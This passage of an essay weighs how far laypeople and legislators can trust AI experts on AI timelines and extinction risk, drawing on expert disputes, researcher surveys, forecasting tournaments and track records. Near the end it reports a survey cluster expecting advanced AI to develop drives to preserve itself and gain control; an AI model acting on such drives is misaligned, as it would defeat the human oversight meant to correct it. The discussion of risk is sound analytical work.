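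The blogger Scott Alexander collected these examples in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, and replied with his own list of prominent AI researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or about a coming takeoff in machine intelligence, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The list refuted the claim that no real experts were worried, but it couldn't show how many were, because Alexander had picked his names just as the journalists had picked theirs. He also doubted that the researchers on the two lists disagreed very much. The sceptics mostly said that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and he agreed with both points.

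The argument about who counts as a real expert changed in 2023, when Hinton and Bengio spoke up about the danger of AI. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* notes that their support lent credence to people working on AI safety, who had long been criticised for having few machine learning experts on their side. A layperson who had followed the journalists' advice in 2015 and trusted only the people who build AI would now have to take the danger seriously. Cantrill would tell her that those people are out of their depth. He wasn't one of the 2015 sceptics, so he isn't contradicting himself, but "listen to the real experts" is a poor rule if people keep changing who counts as one.

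Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to develop and popularize the case for worrying about AI, would rather have readers judge the arguments than defer to experts. He and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement has a page called *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* The page doesn't quote Feynman, but its advice to "evaluate the arguments" is close to his. It points out that three researchers shared the Turing Award for deep learning, and that Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. The supplement treats this disagreement as a sign that the field is immature, like alchemy.

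Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems can become powerful while the field is still immature, because engineers grow them without understanding how they work inside. A field's immaturity is usually reassuring, since physicists who were still arguing about what matter is made of were in no position to build an atomic bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to physicists setting off larger and larger explosions while bickering about basic principles.

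The comparison with alchemy explains well why ignorance might be dangerous, but it's less clear that the disagreement among experts proves much ignorance. Hinton and LeCun disagree mainly about machines that nobody has built yet, and people in mature fields disagree about such machines too. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy. According to Russell, whom Slate Star Codex quotes, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement among experts doesn't establish their thesis. If AI is like alchemy, there is also less reason to trust researchers' estimates of the danger, whether they are alarmed or calm.

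They also cite expert opinion in addition to making arguments. The same page reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50%, and that more than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement on the risk. Another page of the supplement, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, collects similar opinions. Citing them is reasonable because expert opinion is evidence, but readers then have to weigh the opinions of LeCun and Ng too.

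The one-sentence statement of 2023 says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it although he doesn't think that AI could cause human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explains that he took it to mean that AI poses a risk similar to the other two, one worth taking seriously but not panicking over. Newspapers, however, reported that experts had warned of extinction. A signature shows that someone wants governments to pay attention, but not how likely they think extinction is, so it is weaker evidence than it looks, even before one allows for signatories who influenced each other.

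### Deferring a little

People who defend some deference to AI experts don't quote Feynman, but they could point out that he told doubters to listen to all the evidence and called for respect as well as disrespect towards the past.

In a 2017 post on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner wrote that he might know "absolutely nothing about AI", but that he knew what it meant when experts in a field were sharply divided. Economists can list many colleagues on both sides of the minimum wage debate, and he thinks this is because they don't know enough to tell who is right. If the same is true of a threat to human existence, he wrote, "then I'm very worried". He wouldn't be reassured until people like Hawking, Gates and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were.

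Sumner and Andreessen both start from the ignorance of experts, but Sumner concludes that we should worry about AI and Andreessen concludes that we shouldn't. Sumner has the better argument. Even a small chance of human extinction deserves attention, so he only needs the experts to be unsure, whereas Andreessen needs to know that the worried experts are wrong.

A reader objected that Sumner's worried experts were a physicist, a philosopher and two technologists who hadn't worked much on AI. Sumner replied that the calm of AI researchers didn't reassure him, because he would expect them to be calm even if there were hidden dangers. That's a fair use of the likelihood ratio, but a sceptic could reply that people who have built careers on warning would warn even if there were no danger. The reader's objection is much weaker now that Hinton and Bengio are among the worried. Sumner's argument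 gives legislators little guidance, though. He said that how to respond to the threat was a separate question, which he wasn't competent to answer.

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky was saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and many readers seemed to believe it largely because he did. This worried Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, because some decisions depend on whether the risk is more like 5% or 99%. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) accepts that newcomers should defer to some extent to people who have thought about AI risk for years, but argues that they shouldn't give Yudkowsky more weight than any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject.

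Garfinkel's evidence is Yudkowsky's track record. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would rapidly rewrite itself and transform the world. AI has instead advanced by using enormous amounts of data and computing power. Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked these examples and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. He also says that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has often warned against it.

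Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He said cautious researchers have cleaner records mostly because they have never made big claims. He thinks we should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously, and worry less about his exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving unusually reliable probabilities.

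Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that the probabilities can matter a lot to people making decisions. For example, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a difference in only one future in 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, but in more than half of futures if that chance is below 50%.

Ngo replied that you should first correct Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence and then give his view a good deal of weight. Suppose that the value of funding Yudkowsky's research depends on a few key claims, which he thinks are 90% likely to be true and all other researchers think are 10% likely. If you halve his figure and give it 30% of the weight, you get

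0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This makes the research about twice as valuable as it would be at 10%, and Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a decision in such an uncertain field. But this conclusion depends heavily on the halving, which would turn a 99.99% chance of doom into 50% and Shah's factor of 10,000 into a factor of two. Ngo would listen to Yudkowsky more than Garfinkel would, but neither would adopt Yudkowsky's number.

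Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his main claim, because he had listed Yudkowsky's mistakes without properly weighing them against Yudkowsky's longer experience. He also said he should have explained how he chose the examples. But he stood by the charge of overconfidence, and pointed out that someone who believes a thing before everybody else may have seen the evidence sooner, or may need less evidence to be convinced.

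By 2026, people on forums about AI risk were asking whether they should form their own AI timelines. One poster, only half joking, had considered assigning each face of a die to a different forecaster, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. The poster gave up this kind of deference, partly because someone who defers blindly can't respond to new evidence, and partly because an average of many forecasts is only useful if the forecasters think for themselves. But hardly anyone will ignore every existing forecast and build their own model of AI progress, so the poster recommended deferring to experts while learning why they believe what they do. This is close to what Feynman told the teachers.

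In a separate argument about superforecasters, one poster wrote that their views on AI should change almost nobody's mind, because they had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and the ones the poster had met didn't know much about AI. Another replied that AI's effects also depend on regulation and how quickly people adopt it, and that nobody has a track record in all of these. The second poster also called it circular to dismiss superforecasters for rejecting arguments that you already find convincing. The first poster denied this, saying that one good reason to defer to people is that they make arguments you can see are correct. That test may work for an AI researcher, but a legislator is considering deferring because she often can't tell which arguments are correct.

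She may soon be able to defer to AI forecasters too. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says a start-up founder told him that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes him. A record like that is good evidence that an AI can forecast the kinds of questions Kalshi settles within months, but much weaker evidence that it can forecast whether AI will cause human extinction.

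## How well AI experts have forecast

Feynman told the teachers to ask how the scientists found out. For forecasts, that means asking what the experts predicted, what happened, and how anyone checked. Enough predictions about AI can now be checked to give a rough idea of who was right about what.

### What 2,778 researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The researchers emailed about 18,500 working addresses, offered $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it wouldn't attract mainly people with strong views. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) replied. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities for each milestone. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in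 which the average reached 50%.

That year was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But when the team asked other respondents about occupations instead of tasks, the answer was 2116. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The team told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Respondents may have been more cautious about jobs because they had just answered questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver.

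The wording of the question also affected the answers in another way. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. So there is no single expert date for a layperson to defer to. The dates also change between surveys. A similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060 for tasks and 2164 for jobs.

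The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected that by about 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch, and download and fine-tune a language model. Coding agents can already do both. Respondents thought the hardest task was solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and put it 27 years away. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

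Some milestones should arrive early, since a 50% date means an even chance of arriving before it. But three years instead of 27 is a bad miss, and the researchers weren't getting any closer. As Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out, a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers put the same milestone at about 2054. Todd adds that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. That goes most of the way to another milestone, routinely proving theorems fit for top journals, which the 2023 respondents put 22 years off. (The full wording also requires the AI to come up with the theorems.)

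### Specialists against superforecasters

Unlike a survey, a tournament can reward people for being right. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It had four stages and offered incentives for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

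By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
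| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The specialists did better on all four, though they also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The forum poster who complained that superforecasters had underestimated AI was right about these questions.

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because specialists were more overoptimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. In both fields, specialists expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did, which helped them on AI and hurt them on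 climate. Their lead on AI could come partly from knowing the field and partly from a general optimism about technology, and four questions are too few to separate the two.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median didn't clearly beat the rule. A legislator who wants to know what AI will do next year may therefore learn as much from a graph of AI progress over the last few years as from an expert's opinion.

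### The panel that keeps being surprised

The institute now also runs a panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, who answer new questions every month. In the panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This was much sooner than the 2054 forecast in the researchers' survey, but the panel's question was easier because it counted substantial help.

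The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. One question was about the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures for AI models. This is the length of software task that an AI completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

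The same panel forecast whether and when most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in their occupations, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if they do. Superforecasters said 2047. Forecasts of what panelists will agree on are easy to misread, and the institute had to correct an earlier report after a reader showed that it had misdescribed a question of this kind.

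This date is surprisingly close to the 2023 survey's 2047, which should have been later because that survey also covered physical work. The two groups of experts differ, and the panel includes economists. Still, a forecaster who sees most of a year's predicted progress arrive in three weeks might be expected to bring her more distant dates forward too. The panel did raise its estimate of AI's impact by 2040, but the experts raised it by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

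Todd scored a wider set of forecasts from the past 18 months, including some of his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, that specialists also underestimated it, and that the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. He says you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This counts against Goldman's test for bias, which would have led a novice to discount the company heads most of all. But Todd's scoring is informal, and nearly everyone did better on the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they have been right.

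### Expecting too much

Specialists have also overestimated AI. In a trial published in 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. Machine learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. The programmers instead took 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing the tasks, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

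This resembles Hinton's mistake about radiologists, because the specialists knew what the tools could do in tests but not how they would fit into a working day. But the trial was small, and the tools soon improved. METR tried a follow-up and reported in early 2026 that AI was probably speeding programmers up, but it couldn't measure by how much because many of them no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The slowdown would therefore be a poor guide to today's tools, even though the trial measured the effect of early 2025 tools well.

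The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has made errors in both directions. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over all coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They deserve credit for making predictions that could be proved wrong and then grading them in public. By February 2026, the group had already pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three years, mostly because it had come to expect AI to help less with AI research.

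One group of forecasters underestimated how much AI would speed up AI progress. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

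Feynman recommended changing your mind when the evidence changes, but the earlier forecast lasted only three months. The new one relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Other people changed their predicted dates at about the same time. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts saying that superintelligence may arrive as early as 2027. If most of them were reacting to the same estimate, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the estimate itself.

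The researcher Ege Erdil disagreed. In a debate on 27 November, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He and the AI Futures Project can't both be nearly right. Most people won't be able to tell whose reasoning is better, but at the end of 2027 anyone will be able to see whether AI has replaced the best AI researchers.

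### "For all I know, thousands of years"

In *On being wrong about AI*, a blog post from December 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson regrets telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He thought then that he was being radically uncertain. In hindsight, he says, he had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change.

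Aaronson had said that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", and it's instructive to take that literally. Suppose he had spread his probability evenly over the exponent, from 1 year (10⁰) to 10,000 years (10⁴). The chance of superhuman AI within 20 years would then have been

log₁₀(20) / 4 ≈ 0.33

So a person that uncertain in 2009 should have given it a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2029, which is high enough to warrant concern. Anyone who concludes from experts' ignorance that little will happen soon is making the same mistake Aaronson made.

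He also made the mistake of deferring to experts. In 2014 it occurred to him that someone could build a much better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying this, and assumed they had a good reason that he didn't know. Feynman's dictum would have helped him, at least if it had led him to ask them why.

### Extinction has no track record

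Forecasts of AI timelines can be checked against events, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50%. Nobody can check that estimate before it is too late to act on it.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 short-run questions had about the same views on long-term risks as the less accurate ones, so accuracy on those questions doesn't settle whom to believe about the risks. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, about 170 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

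Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median was 5%. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, and the median was 10%. But losing control of AI is only one way this could happen, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk as nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of the odds of rare events.

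A forecaster's number sometimes means less than it appears to. When people criticized Aaronson for putting the risk at only 2%, he jokingly replied that he had taken the geometric mean of the 50% his rationalist friends would consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends would. He also explained that the figure covered one classic scenario, and that he thought catastrophes in which AI plays some part were much more likely.

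For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, mostly authors at a major conference, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, so they tend to think that future systems won't have their own goals, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risks of catastrophe. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

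The least worried respondents also knew the least about research on AI safety. In the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Field concludes that better explanations of such concepts would help. Better explanations might help, but the survey can't show that learning these concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to learn them. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their own finding that respondents who had thought more about the question gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction. Most of Field's safety researchers, about ten people, also came from a single fellowship programme. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the other respondents about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic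 could argue that they worry because they know less about it.

Some of the disagreements among Field's respondents can be checked. 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and those who agreed tended to take the sceptical side on other questions too. That is a claim about timelines, and the evidence since then has counted against it. A researcher's calm now deserves less weight if it rested only on AGI being remote, but fast progress in mathematics doesn't refute a researcher who was calm because she expected AI systems to stay controllable.

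### Which claims have earned weight

Specialists' forecasts deserve a fair amount of weight on what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or two, particularly in mathematics and programming. They have been more accurate than superforecasters in this area, but have mostly expected progress to be slower than it was, so a layperson should assume somewhat earlier dates than they give. Their forecasts deserve less weight on what happens when people use AI in practice, where a trial or a look at a hospital can show that a confident forecast was wrong. Nobody's exact date for AGI deserves much weight, but a legislator shouldn't plan as if AGI were impossible in the next few years. Even in 2023, the surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2027.

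Experts' probabilities of extinction have no track record to give them weight. The legislator has no past cases to count, so she can't work out a likelihood ratio for the experts' warnings. She can still take the warnings seriously for the reasons the experts give. She can also consider a survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), in which more than half the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Like the signatures on the 2023 statement, that result isn't an estimate of the risk.

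Some indirect evidence should be available by 2030. The worried and sceptical groups in the institute's project looked for questions that would be answered by then and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk. The next batch of tournament questions is also due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.
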